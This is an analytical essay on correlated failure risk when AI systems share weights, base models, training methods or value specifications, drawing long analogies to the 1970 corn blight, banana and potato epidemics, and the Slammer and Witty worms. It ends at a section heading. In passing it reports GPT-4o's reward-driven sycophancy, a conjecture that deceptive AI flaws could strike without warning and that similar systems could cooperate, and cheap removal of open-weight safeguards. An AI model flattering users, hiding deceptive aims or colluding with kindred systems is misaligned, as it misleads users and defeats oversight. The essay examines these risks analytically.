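# Monoculture risk when most AI systems share one value lineage

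## What it means for AI systems to share one value lineage

In AI safety, monoculture risk is the danger that many AI systems fail together because they are alike. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the whole harvest when growers plant one variety over a wide area. Computer security writers later applied it to networks in which most machines run the same software. If most advanced AI systems descend from one model line and their developers trained them toward the same values, those systems will all share any mistake in those values. Using one of them to check another will not help much, because the checker has the same mistake.

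A value lineage is a family of AI models whose values come from a common source. "Values" here means roughly what Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* calls character. These are the stable dispositions, such as how honest or obedient a system is, that shape what it does when it faces an ethical choice or conflicting considerations. There are several kinds of common source, and a flaw spreads differently through each.

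### Levels of sameness

AI systems are most alike when they have identical weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Everyone who runs a copy of the same weights file runs the same model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 32.9 million downloads in February 2026 for just six small models in the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3 series, which is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights. Downloads are a poor measure of how many copies are running, since automated tests download the same file repeatedly, while a large company may download it once and serve millions of people. Still, a defect in one of those files is in every copy of it. Two products with the same weights can behave differently if they have different system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to the model) or output filters, both of which Forethought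 counts as part of an AI's character.

AI systems can also share a base model, a general model that developers train further to make more specialised ones. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from China's Moonshot AI, and Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen for its guest assistant and its support summaries. Both examples come from a congressional investigation described in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It is less clear how much of the base model's values survive this customising. In a foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran the investigation jointly with the House's select committee on China, says that a model can pass into other products under a new name with its original training and behaviour intact. It also warns that a user can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese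 open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. These claims are compatible, because a model can keep whatever later developers leave unchanged even if some of what the original developer put in can be removed for little money.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can link models that share no weights. According to the committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest outputs from leading American models and replicate their capabilities. If this also transferred values, a value lineage can pass from one company to its rival without any record.

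Developers can also share a training method without sharing weights or outputs. A blogger writing as prue (2025) observes in *AI in Government* that the leading models use variants of one architecture, the transformer, that their training data overlap, and that labs' tuning techniques often converge. If a shared method rewards the wrong thing, it could produce the same flaw independently in several models. Sharing a method links models less closely than sharing an ancestor, because small differences in how each lab applies the method may be enough to avoid the flaw.

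Last, models can share a value specification, the written document or training target that defines how a model should behave and what it should care about. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec are the best-known current examples. If a company trains successive models toward one document, an error in it can recur even if the data and architecture change. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate documents, so an error in only one of them would affect only that company's models.

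### Flaws in values, faults in ability, outages

Many faults in AI systems have nothing to do with their values, but the excessive agreeableness of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 was a flaw in values. The model could give franker answers, but training had pushed it toward seeking approval. OpenAI attributed the problem to changes in the reward signal used in training, including the addition of users' up and down votes.

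AI systems can share a weakness without sharing a flaw in their values. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, while most of the open-weight models in the comparison scored under 10%, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news account of a report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The low scorers share a lack of ability, which can be explained without supposing that they have the wrong aims. A rough way to tell the two kinds of fault apart is to ask whether more knowledge or skill would fix the problem. More skill would fix a failed chemistry calculation, but it might only make a model that flatters users better at flattery.

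An outage that hits many AI systems is also different from a flaw in their shared values. Most advanced AI runs on Nvidia chips, and prue points out that a malfunction in the chips' drivers or a security hole in their firmware could disable many systems at once. This would not change the systems' values. Operators also notice an outage because the service stops, and they look for a substitute. A system with flawed values keeps working, and its users may be pleased with it, since people vote for flattery.

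### Common cause and cascade

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each system failed independently. This can happen in two ways. In a common-cause failure, one event or defect directly makes several systems fail. In a cascade, failure spreads from one system to another.

An invented scenario in prue's essay contains both a common-cause failure and a cascade. Several governments use AI systems of similar design to interpret each other's diplomatic and military signals, and the developers have tuned those systems on overlapping collections of diplomatic text. Each system, on its own, misreads some minor military drills as preparation for war and advises aggressive countermeasures. The common cause of these errors is the systems' similar design and training. The cascade begins when the governments follow the advice, because each side's countermeasures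 give the other something real to react to. The author calls the scenario "somewhat absurd", and it is not evidence that anything like this will happen, but it shows the difference between the two mechanisms.

Cascades and common-cause failures call for different remedies. Cutting the links between systems will stop a cascade but not a common-cause failure, because two unconnected copies still have the same defect. Replacing some of the copies with an unrelated model helps against common-cause failures. It also helps against a cascade if the unrelated model would not act on bad output from its neighbours.

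The monoculture argument is mainly about common causes, but a shared flaw alone doesn't make systems fail at the same time. A defect can have no effect in a million copies until some input triggers it. If users supply that input on different days, the failures will be spread over months, and the developer may fix the defect after the first few. Systems will fail "everywhere at once" only if the flaw shows in ordinary use or the same triggering event reaches most of the copies at about the same time.

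### Reasons to expect uniformity

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave the best-known explanation of why AI systems would be this much alike, based mostly on costs. Training an advanced system costs far more than running one, so whoever has trained the first such system can afford to run many copies, and will find it cheaper to adapt them to new jobs than to train a new system for each. Other organisations would also save money by using the existing system, so most of them will buy or license it. A few will insist on having their own, such as a government that does not want to depend on a rival's. Hubinger expected even these to copy the recipe that had already worked, because a failed training run is very expensive. Developers also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which tends to pass on the earlier generation's values. He thought more reckless developers would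 turn up eventually, but with systems well behind the best.

He concluded that either nearly all systems would be aligned (pursuing what their developers intended) or nearly all would be misaligned, and that a mix was unlikely. He also inferred that a deceptive flaw might give no warning before it did serious harm, and that systems this similar would find it easy to cooperate, though each inference needs further premises.

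AI systems can share one value lineage without a monopoly. Hubinger thought it quite plausible that many competing organisations would develop AI gradually and still end up with basically the same systems. One company could also, in principle, build several very different systems.

Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, replied that one should always say "homogeneous *in what*". He predicted that AI systems would have the same algorithms but different fine-tuning data, since developers would adapt them to different tasks. Shah argued that Hubinger's points about cost and imitation support sameness of algorithms but not sameness of values, because values depend significantly on the later training. He did expect most systems to end up similarly aligned, but because people would work to make them so. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning merely directs it to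 a task and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. Another participant in the exchange objected that however expensive the first training run is, somebody will do a second one after seeing the first succeed.

So far Hubinger has been more right about the companies that follow than about those that lead. Airbnb and DoorDash told the congressional investigators that they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they use, and it is hard to justify building a model when one is available for free. But several leading companies have paid to train their own. Forethought expects only a handful of companies to lead, and thinks their approaches may be correlated because they copy from each other what seems to work. Yet it also finds meaningful differences between Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which is some evidence that imitation leaves room for distinct values.

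### Who supplies the models in late 2026

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmark scores, were closed and the next four were open-weight. Developers of closed models sell access and keep the weights private. Hugging Face estimates that leading open models match the best closed models' scores two to five months later. Mozilla also found that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, were open-weight, measured by volume of text. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. These figures probably overstate the open share of all AI use because they exclude people who use a closed company's own app.

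Open-weight models affect value lineages mainly as starting points for other models, and Qwen is the dominant family. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and other adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Counts of Qwen's total derivatives vary by source. Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, compared with 82,506 for Google. By the end of November, the Qwen figure had passed 170,000. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in an August statement to Fortune (2026).

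Large models show the same dependence. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the summer report, states that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters (individual weights) that American developers released from January to July were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some of those adaptations only convert the file format or store the weights at lower precision, which should leave the values nearly unchanged, while others involve further training.

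These figures overstate monoculture. Hardly anyone uses most of the descendants. On Hugging Face, 85.6% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. Qwen is also a brand name covering more than 460 released models, and a flaw in one may not be in another. The leading ancestor can change quickly. Meta's Llama models were once the usual starting point, but Meta's share of new adaptations fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey also use both open and closed models.

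Some descendants of a base model also go uncounted. Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned that it was built on a Moonshot model only when an independent developer identified it. As long as companies don't have to disclose which models they build on, nobody can count a base model's descendants with any confidence.

My best reading of all this would be an impersonal one: late 2026 has no single value lineage.

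There are a handful of closed frontier model lines and a large number of adapted models, for which one family is by far the most common ancestor. The adapted models come closest to a monoculture, but their later training also varies the most, which is the situation Shah described.

### What an argument by analogy must show

Much of the case for worrying about uniform AI values rests on analogies with crops and computer networks. Such an analogy starts with a source case, in which something failed, and infers that a less familiar target case may fail in the same way. This inference is sound only if the feature that caused the failure is also present in the target case and nothing in the target case blocks its effect.

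In the House committee's report, the chairmen compare Chinese open-weight models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Both the models and the equipment were cheap and spread quickly, but the equipment was expensive to remove because it was physically installed and someone had to go out and replace it. The chairmen acknowledge this difference and argue that it makes things worse, because a renamed copy of a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but said that it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. Those other uses don't involve the slow replacement work that made the Huawei equipment expensive to remove, even if the prices are similar.

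An argument about monoculture risk in AI values, like one about crops or software, has to identify the shared trait that could cause many members to fail together. Two fields of one crop variety die of the same fungus because their plants share the trait that the fungus exploits. Other shared traits, such as height, are irrelevant. For AI systems, the trait must be a disposition that most members of the lineage actually have and that the same circumstances would bring out in most of them. Common ancestry makes such a trait more likely, but later training may have removed it.

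## Crop epidemics and the shared traits behind them

In 1970 southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop. It is the best farming example of monoculture risk because plant scientists have since traced the plants' shared vulnerability to a single gene and can explain why breeders spread it.

### How Texas cytoplasm took over

Seed companies make hybrid maize by crossing two inbred lines planted side by side. The seed-bearing plants must not fertilise themselves, so workers used to pull off their tassels, the male flowers, by hand. By the end of the 1930s all the maize in the Corn Belt was hybrid, according to UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), so this work was needed on a large scale. Breeders avoided it by using a Texas variety whose cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, made its pollen sterile.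 Seed-bearing plants with Texas cytoplasm needed no detasselling, and a gene from the other parent restored fertility in the plants that farmers grew.

Breeders knew of other sources of male sterility, but the Texas one became popular because it didn't break down in hot weather, Shike notes in *When the Corn Died*. By 1970 at least 80% of the country's hybrid maize carried it, according to Doyle (2001) in *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President*, an online repost of a chapter from a 1985 book. Sidik puts the share as high as 90% in *Next pandemic could strike crops not people*.

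The gene that makes the pollen sterile is T-urf13. It sits in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and arose through accidental recombination. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* (Condon, Leng and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a hybrid of pieces from two mitochondrial genes and one chloroplast gene. Most of its sequence comes from DNA that normally codes for no protein, according to *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*. Its protein, URF13, lodges in the inner membrane of the mitochondria. How URF13 makes pollen sterile is still unclear, but how it kills cells is better understood. When certain molecules bind to it, it opens pores in the membrane, the membrane loses its electrical charge and the cell dies, according to *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid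 contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility*.

In 1970 a new strain of fungus, race T, supplied such a molecule. Plant pathologists had known the fungus since 1925 as a minor pest, but race T had about a million extra letters of DNA, including the genes for T-toxin, a poison to which maize with URF13 is sensitive. Haridas, González and colleagues (2023), in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, found the toxin genes in the same arrangement in all the race T strains they sequenced, which suggests that the race arose only once, though nobody knows when.

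### The summer of 1970

The first report came from southern Florida in February. By mid-June the disease covered all of Florida and most of Mississippi, and by September it had reached Minnesota and Wisconsin. In warm, wet weather the fungus produced a new generation every ten days, and in some places it killed a whole stand of maize in about ten days. Corn Belt farmers had already planted when the spores began moving toward them. On 1 August the Department of Agriculture was still predicting a record harvest. Two weeks later traders at the Chicago Board of Trade bought and sold 193 million bushels of maize in a day, breaking a record that had stood for 122 years.

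The national yield fell from 83.9 to 71.7 bushels an acre, and farmers lost about a billion bushels, then worth about $1 billion. Most estimates of the loss are 15% or 16% of the crop, though Shike gives 25%. Some southern states lost more than half their crop.

These losses were much smaller than the share of maize that carried the weakness. If maize with normal cytoplasm lost nothing, the susceptible maize lost about a fifth of its yield on average. Weather accounted for much of the difference. Arthur Hooker, a University of Illinois pathologist who helped to identify race T, pointed out in 1972 that dry conditions had slowed the disease in the western Corn Belt and that northern states had enjoyed an unusually good growing year. The 15% loss therefore depended on that summer's rainfall as well as the shared weakness, and it would have been higher if August had been wetter.

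The epidemic was partly a cascade, since spores carried the disease from field to field, but it could cross half a continent only because most of the fields on the way had the same defect. Terry Williams, then a new hire at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, had given his father enough seed to plant 15 acres in Indiana with a hybrid that Pioneer had not yet put into Texas cytoplasm. Shike quotes him recalling that farmers drove from all over to see the field and find out what his father had done differently.

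### Warnings before 1970

As early as 1957, two plant breeders in the Philippines saw the fungus ravage hybrids they had made from American inbred lines with Texas cytoplasm. They published reports in 1962 and 1965. (*Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the discovery of the new race in the Philippines to 1961.) Donald Duvick, a breeder at Pioneer, replied in 1965 that he knew of no difference between the two cytoplasms in the United States. He suggested that the Texas plants were slightly less vigorous and that the Philippine environment made this worse.

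In 1963 Hooker and his colleagues went further and exposed the same inbred lines, with both kinds of cytoplasm, to the fungus. They used a strain other than race T, saw no difference and didn't publish. The experiment compared the right plants, but it could not have revealed the flaw because only race T triggers it.

Pathologists in Wisconsin got closer by luck. In the cool, wet spring of 1968, a different disease, yellow leaf blight, broke out in the state's seed fields. Gayle Worf of the University of Wisconsin noticed that the female plants, which had Texas cytoplasm, were badly blighted, while the male plants beside them were nearly healthy. He and his colleague Deane Arny planted inbreds that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm, and only the Texas versions were susceptible. That autumn Worf told a meeting of seed producers to go back to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable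 sites. The trade's chief distributor of inbred seed stood up and asked, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?", according to an account Worf wrote some fifty years later.

Yellow leaf blight comes from another species of fungus, which makes its own toxin. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, note that the fungus has the same biological specificity as race T and appeared at about the same time. Both pathogens exploited the same cytoplasm, and the milder one came early enough to serve as a warning.

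Funk Brothers, an Illinois seed company, noticed by 1968 that the popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable and switched back to an older kind, but most of the industry did not. Hooker's group isolated race T from an Illinois field in September 1969, when the seed for 1970 had already been produced. His paper warning that most of the country's maize was uniformly susceptible came out in August 1970, in the middle of the epidemic.

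Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, argue that textbooks have blamed breeders unfairly, and that the epidemic was an unusual and unlucky result of an honest improvement in seed production. Their argument has considerable merit. In almost every other crop disease, genes in the nucleus determined whether a plant was resistant, so breeders had little reason to worry about cytoplasm. Duvick said in MPR's radio report *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders hadn't known that the sterility came with a susceptibility. But bad luck explains the decisions of 1963 better than those of 1969. By 1969, seed producers had heard the results of a controlled comparison and a practical recommendation, and a competitor had already changed course.

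### Replacing the cytoplasm

The seed companies ended the epidemic by returning to normal cytoplasm and to pulling tassels. They could do this quickly because they didn't have to breed anything new. Inbred lines already existed with both kinds of cytoplasm, and switching the cytoplasm didn't change the genes in the nucleus, which gave a hybrid most of the traits farmers liked.

The companies didn't have enough resistant seed. They grew extra over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, but by Doyle's figures the new resistant seed was enough for only about 23% of the 1971 crop. Shike's figure is about half, including seed that was only partly resistant. The companies sent much of the best seed to the South, hoping to create a buffer zone, and sold susceptible seed in the cooler and drier states. Midwestern farmers got blends that were supposedly half resistant, and one farmer complained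 that he couldn't find the half without blight. Controlled field trials of mixed varieties are a much better test of blending than this emergency. A black market developed, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload of resistant seed.

Losses in 1971 were minimal, even though observers had spotted the blight in 581 counties by July. The replacement seed was only part of the reason, since the spring was cool and dry and the Corn Belt summer was fairly dry too. By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone, and the crisis was over. The average price of a bushel of seed rose from $13.70 in 1969 to $25 in 1974, partly because resistant seed was harder to produce, although prices in general also rose in those years.

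### The Academy's report

The National Academy of Sciences reported its findings in August 1972 in the National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*. The report blamed "a quirk in the technology" that had made the country's maize plants as alike as identical twins, so that whatever made one susceptible made them all susceptible. It judged most of the other crops it examined "impressively uniform genetically and impressively vulnerable". It traced the uniformity to economic and legislative causes, such as food companies that wanted one kind of crop and marketing rules that required specific kinds of fruit and vegetables. On this view, breeders could not solve the problem just by being more careful, because their customers were paying for uniformity.

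The committee recommended that farmers grow more varieties of each crop, that breeders widen the genetic diversity of their stock, and that the government do more to collect and store the world's disappearing seed varieties. Nine years later Duvick surveyed the leaders of 125 American breeding programmes to find out what had changed, and 101 replied. He published the results in 1984. The table shows how much of each crop depended on its six leading varieties, or, for maize, on six inbred parents.

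| Crop | 1970 | 1980 (wheat: 1979) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 68% | 38% |
| Soybean | 56% | 42% |
| Wheat | 41% | 38% |
| Maize | 71% | 43% |

Duvick's *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* reports that the breeders did not consider genetic vulnerability a major threat at the time, and only 5% of the maize breeders called it serious. They knew their crops well, but so did Duvick in 1965, so their expertise does not guarantee that they were right. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) also records the breeder Stephen Smith's objection that more varieties do not necessarily mean more diversity, because many varieties have the same ancestors.

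### Potatoes in Ireland

Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of tuber, so all the plants of one variety are clones. In the 1840s the Irish poor relied heavily on one high-yielding variety, the Lumper, and many ate little else. Late blight reached Ireland in 1845, ruined a large part of that year's crop and destroyed most of the next. About a million people died and at least as many emigrated.

Planting clones only partly explains the Irish potato famine. The National Research Council groups the blight with other epidemics in which a pathogen reached a region where the crop had developed without exposure to it, and the same blight destroyed other potato varieties elsewhere in Europe. A more mixed Irish crop might have helped, but it is hard to say how much. Far fewer people died in Belgium and the Netherlands. In Ireland, labourers who had lost their potatoes could not afford the grain that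 merchants kept exporting, and in 1847 the British government closed its soup kitchens and left Irish ratepayers to pay for relief.

Sidik reports that the American blight of 1970 destroyed more calories than Ireland lost in the famine. Yet Americans barely noticed, because the country had surplus maize from earlier years and could feed other grains to its animals. Doyle quotes the biologist H. Garrison Wilkes, who observed that a failure on that scale would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from maize. The number of plants that fail together is therefore a poor guide to how many people suffer, which also depends on whether they have an affordable substitute.

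### Bananas, twice

Export bananas are clones too. In the first half of the twentieth century, nearly all of them were one variety, Gros Michel. Panama disease, a wilt caused by a soil fungus, eventually made it unprofitable to grow on a large scale. By the 1960s the companies had switched to Cavendish, which resisted the strain that was killing Gros Michel, but they planted it just as uniformly. Cavendish now makes up about 90% of export production, according to the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC).

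Another strain of the fungus, Tropical Race 4, kills Cavendish bananas and can cause yield losses of up to 100%. A Food and Agriculture Organization official quoted in The Star's *FAO scientists warn banana disease remains major threat to plantations worldwide* (2026) said that the fungus stays in the soil for decades and that nothing controls it effectively once it is established. The IPPC lists 21 affected countries, and more recent counts are slightly higher. According to FreshPlaza's *Switching to Fairtrade bananas helps growers prevent the spread of TR4*, the strain first reached Latin America in 2019, in Colombia, and then appeared in Peru in 2021, Venezuela in 2023 and Ecuador in late 2025.

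Ecuador matters most because it supplies more than a quarter of the bananas traded worldwide (FreshPlaza, *Ecuador confirms TR4 on banana farm in El Oro*). Its authorities confirmed a second case of TR4 in July (Espinoza Gutiérrez, 2026, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*). In September they were monitoring two outbreaks, both in El Oro province (Agualongo Cruz, 2026, *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%*). Panama has not detected the fungus, but officials there rehearsed in July for its arrival (Newsroom Panama, 2026, *Fungus That Threatens Banana Plantations*).

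Fusarium wilt spreads much more slowly than the maize blight, which went from Florida to Minnesota in one growing season. A soil fungus can stay in one area for years, so quarantine has a chance of working. But banana growers are still looking for a replacement, which maize growers had within two years. IICA (2026), an agricultural institute of the countries of the Americas, said in June that research on resistant varieties was continuing and that there was still no way to eradicate the disease. Exports are only 16% of banana production, according to Alliance Bioversity-CIAT's *Fusarium wilt of banana*, but the disease also threatens smallholders who grow bananas to eat.

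### Why the weakness spreads with the variety

In maize, the gene that saved labour also made the plants vulnerable to the toxin. In oats, a gene for disease resistance had the same effect. In the 1940s American farmers planted oats bred from a variety called Victoria because they carried a gene, Pc-2, that protects against crown rust. Another fungus then destroyed these oats in 20 states. Condon and colleagues (2013) explain that this fungus makes a toxin, victorin, which causes cells carrying Pc-2 to kill themselves. The toxin works by setting off the same defence that protects the oats against crown rust.

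In bananas and potatoes, the weakness and the desirable traits seem to have separate causes. There is no good reason to think that whatever made Gros Michel easy to ship also made it susceptible to Panama disease. Growers who copy a whole plant get all of its genes, including the bad ones. If a weakness merely comes along with a desirable trait, a breeder may be able to remove the weakness and keep the trait. If the same gene causes both, as with T-urf13 in corn, removing the weakness means giving up the benefit, so seed companies went back to hiring people to pull tassels.

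In both kinds of case, the flaw spreads because the variety carrying it is popular. A variety becomes a monoculture because it outperforms its rivals in some way that growers can see. They can't see its susceptibility to a disease that hasn't arrived yet, so that susceptibility doesn't slow its spread.

### Different labels, same parent

A farmer who planted three fields in 1970 with seed from three different companies, to spread his risk, could still have had Texas cytoplasm in all of them. If 80% of each company's seed had it, the chance of that was about even. Iowa farmers later sued some sixty companies over the blight.

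Hooker noted in 1970 that the country's hybrids came from many different inbred lines and so varied genetically, but their cytoplasm was essentially uniform. Someone who counted brands, hybrids or even inbred parents would have found some diversity, but it was irrelevant to race T. The National Research Council adds that pedigrees of privately bred varieties are often unavailable, so outsiders can't easily check what two products have in common. According to *Genetic Vulnerability and the Relationship of Commercial Germplasms of Maize in Brazil*, the world's main maize hybrids come from crosses involving only seven lines.

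### What made a reserve line useful

The maize epidemic was short because the replacement lacked the trait that made the dominant maize vulnerable, was good enough for farmers to accept, and could be multiplied within a year or two. Duvick found that breeders keep several layers of replacement varieties in reserve. In 1980 American maize breeders had 454 hybrids on the market, many of which farmers hardly planted, and another 7,642 in advanced trials.

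Breeders find it hard to predict which reserve will be useful. When a new virus attacked maize in the southern Corn Belt, Pioneer found resistance in a commercial inbred line with a Cuban ancestor, as one would expect from exotic stock. But when sorghum downy mildew appeared in Texas, several ordinary Corn Belt lines resisted it, while a series of lines derived from Caribbean and Central American varieties had no resistance. Breeders had to expose a line to the disease to learn whether it would survive, because they couldn't judge this from how different it looked from the main crop.

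Even when a replacement is available, people may not use it. The National Research Council gives the example of Sonalika, an Indian wheat variety that farmers kept growing for years after experts removed it from the recommended list because it was susceptible to leaf rust.

### Uniform crops that survived

These histories may make uniformity look more dangerous than it is, because people write them after something has gone wrong. In 1969, the year before the blight, two varieties made up 96% of the American pea crop, and nine made up 95% of the peanut crop. By this measure both crops were more concentrated than maize, yet neither had a famous epidemic in 1970. *Cytoplasm affects grain weight and filled-grain ratio in indica rice* raises a similar concern about WA, a rice cytoplasm that affects how plants react to bacterial blight. Many rice hybrids carry WA, and they have not so far had a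 collapse like that of American maize. However, Texas cytoplasm had been in use for about twenty years by 1970, and a history of it written in 1967 would have described a success.

A handful of famous disasters can't establish how often uniform crops fail, because an estimate would also have to count all of these uneventful years. They also can't establish that diversity would have prevented the damage. The American chestnut was a wild, genetically varied species, but a fungus virtually wiped it out because the trees shared a susceptibility. The National Research Council calls such cases unusual.

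The histories also leave out most of the benefits of uniformity. A 15% loss in one season out of twenty averages less than 1% a year, and one would have to weigh it against two decades of wages that seed companies didn't pay to detasselling crews. Martin Weitzman's economic model of crop specialisation deals with this kind of trade-off. An account of the epidemic alone isn't enough to judge whether planting Texas cytoplasm was a bad decision or a reasonable risk that turned out badly.

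## Software monocultures and the record of mass failures

Maize growers had given up Texas cytoplasm within two years of the epidemic. In *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), seven computer security specialists warned that Microsoft Windows users would find it harder to switch. They argued that almost everyone's computer ran the same operating system, so one weakness could reach most of the world's machines. They also thought Microsoft had made switching too expensive for the market to correct this. Other specialists disputed the argument for years, and one of the seven eventually took part of it back.

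### The 2003 argument

Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, by one market-research firm's count, and another firm put its share above 97%. Geer's group worried mainly about worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next over a network. A worm can spread without checking what each target runs if nearly all of them run the same software. The group pointed out that spare computers help when machines break at random but don't protect against worms, because a worm that can get into one machine can get into an identical spare. Only a different kind of machine helps, and the group compared this to a farmer growing more than one crop.

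They explained the dominance of Windows by lock-in. Microsoft made its applications and operating system depend on each other in undocumented ways, so rivals couldn't replace one piece at a time. People who exchanged Office documents with colleagues needed Office, which didn't run on Linux, so switching to Linux to avoid worms would have meant giving up Office too. The group wanted governments to make Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer Office on other systems, and to allow no operating system more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or in government. They did not want to break Microsoft in two, since that would leave two monopolies.

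The paper also argues separately that Microsoft's software was badly made. The group estimated that its operating systems had four to six times as much code as competing ones. Assuming that flaws increase with the square of the amount of code, they calculated that Microsoft's systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This is a reason to avoid Windows but not uniformity, since everyone could move to one better system. The monoculture argument is that they would then all be exposed to that system's flaws at once.

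Geer lost his job as chief technical officer of the security firm @stake over the paper. Its publisher, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, was a trade group often considered an adversary of Microsoft, as Datamation noted. The association had an obvious interest in a 50% cap, so the paper's evidence, a series of worms, deserves a close look.

### Slammer and Witty

On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured its growth partly by recording traffic sent to an otherwise unused block of internet addresses. At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red, a 2001 worm. Slammer spread so fast because the whole program fitted into one 404-byte packet, which an infected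 machine could send to random addresses without waiting for a reply. It carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic clogged networks so badly that flights were cancelled and cash machines stopped working.

Slammer is weaker evidence for the 2003 argument than it looks. Geer and colleagues wrote that Slammer and an earlier worm, Nimda, had attacked millions of Windows computers. Moore and colleagues counted about 75,000 machines infected by Slammer, though they thought the true number might be considerably higher. Even several times as many would have been a small fraction of all Windows machines, because the flaw was in Microsoft's database program, SQL Server, and its desktop version, not in Windows itself. Machines that looked the same therefore differed in whether they had the flaw, the reverse of the maize hybrids, which had the same cytoplasm despite looking different. Bailey,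 Cooke and colleagues (2005) reported in *The Blaster Worm* that Blaster, a worm that exploited Windows itself in August 2003, infected at least 100,000 machines.

Moore and colleagues also warned that such fast worms made less popular software unsafe. Security specialists had thought that a population of 20,000 or fewer vulnerable machines was too sparse for a worm to find, but the group estimated that a worm like Slammer could infect that many in under an hour. The Witty worm confirmed the danger in March 2004. It attacked security products from one company, Internet Security Systems, and deleted random sections of the hard drives it reached. SDSC, a supercomputer centre in San Diego, reported that Witty infected nearly all the vulnerable machines in about 45 minutes. CAIDA, an internet research group, estimated that there were only about 12,000 of them. So using uncommon software doesn't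 keep a machine safe, but it does limit how many others the same attack can affect.

### What a second system costs

The earliest replies to Geer's group were practical. RedMonk (2003), an industry analyst firm, accepted that a mixed network was less likely to fail all at once but pointed out that its staff would have two sets of weaknesses to watch. The network engineer Scott Bradner (2004) reasoned that if an organisation bought machines from ten vendors that shared no code, any one flaw would put only about 10% of the machines at risk. But he doubted that anyone could name more than three realistic choices of operating system, and he called the warnings about monoculture, including some of his own, "accurate but irrelevant".

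Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, conceded much of this in his 2010 essay *Software Monoculture*. He wrote that computers with the same operating system are much less alike than cloned potatoes, because they have different firewalls, antivirus programs and patches. The Storm worm, for example, had infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought the 2003 paper had understated the cost of diversity. Running half a company on Windows and half on Linux would not double the cost, but it would take more expertise, and he thought one system locked down by experts was safer than two set up by less expert staff. He added that two systems are little better than one, and that a mixed network can even be less secure, since an intruder needs a way into only one part of it.

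Whether a mixed network is less secure depends on what its owner fears most. Suppose that each of two systems has an independent 10% chance of being successfully attacked in a given year. An organisation that runs both has a 19% chance of an intruder getting in somewhere, up from 10%, but only a 1% chance of losing all its machines, down from 10%. The first change matters more to an organisation with secrets to keep, and the second matters more to a hospital. Assuming independence is optimistic, because different operating systems share some weaknesses. In a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, even separately written programs failed together more often than they would have by chance.

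Schneier was also discussing one company's network, whereas the potato famine struck a whole country. Loic Nageleisen, a commenter on the essay, pointed out that if half the companies in a country used another system, half the country would still run when one system failed, and each company could still have the savings of uniformity. Nageleisen added that when a faulty antivirus update disabled the Windows machines at work, a few Linux and Mac machines had kept work going.

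Uniformity also makes repair easier, because a vendor with one product can write one patch for every customer. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that many copies of the same program share the work of watching for flaws and attacks, with any copy that detects one alerting the rest. The proposal takes advantage of monoculture, since a flaw found in one copy is likely to exist in the others. But a patch helps only the people who install it. Slammer struck six months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw. Microsoft was issuing a patch about every six days at the time, and Geer's group observed that ordinary users could not keep up, while operators of critical systems feared that a patch would break something. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers doesn't depend on users to install patches.

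### Which attacks diversity stops

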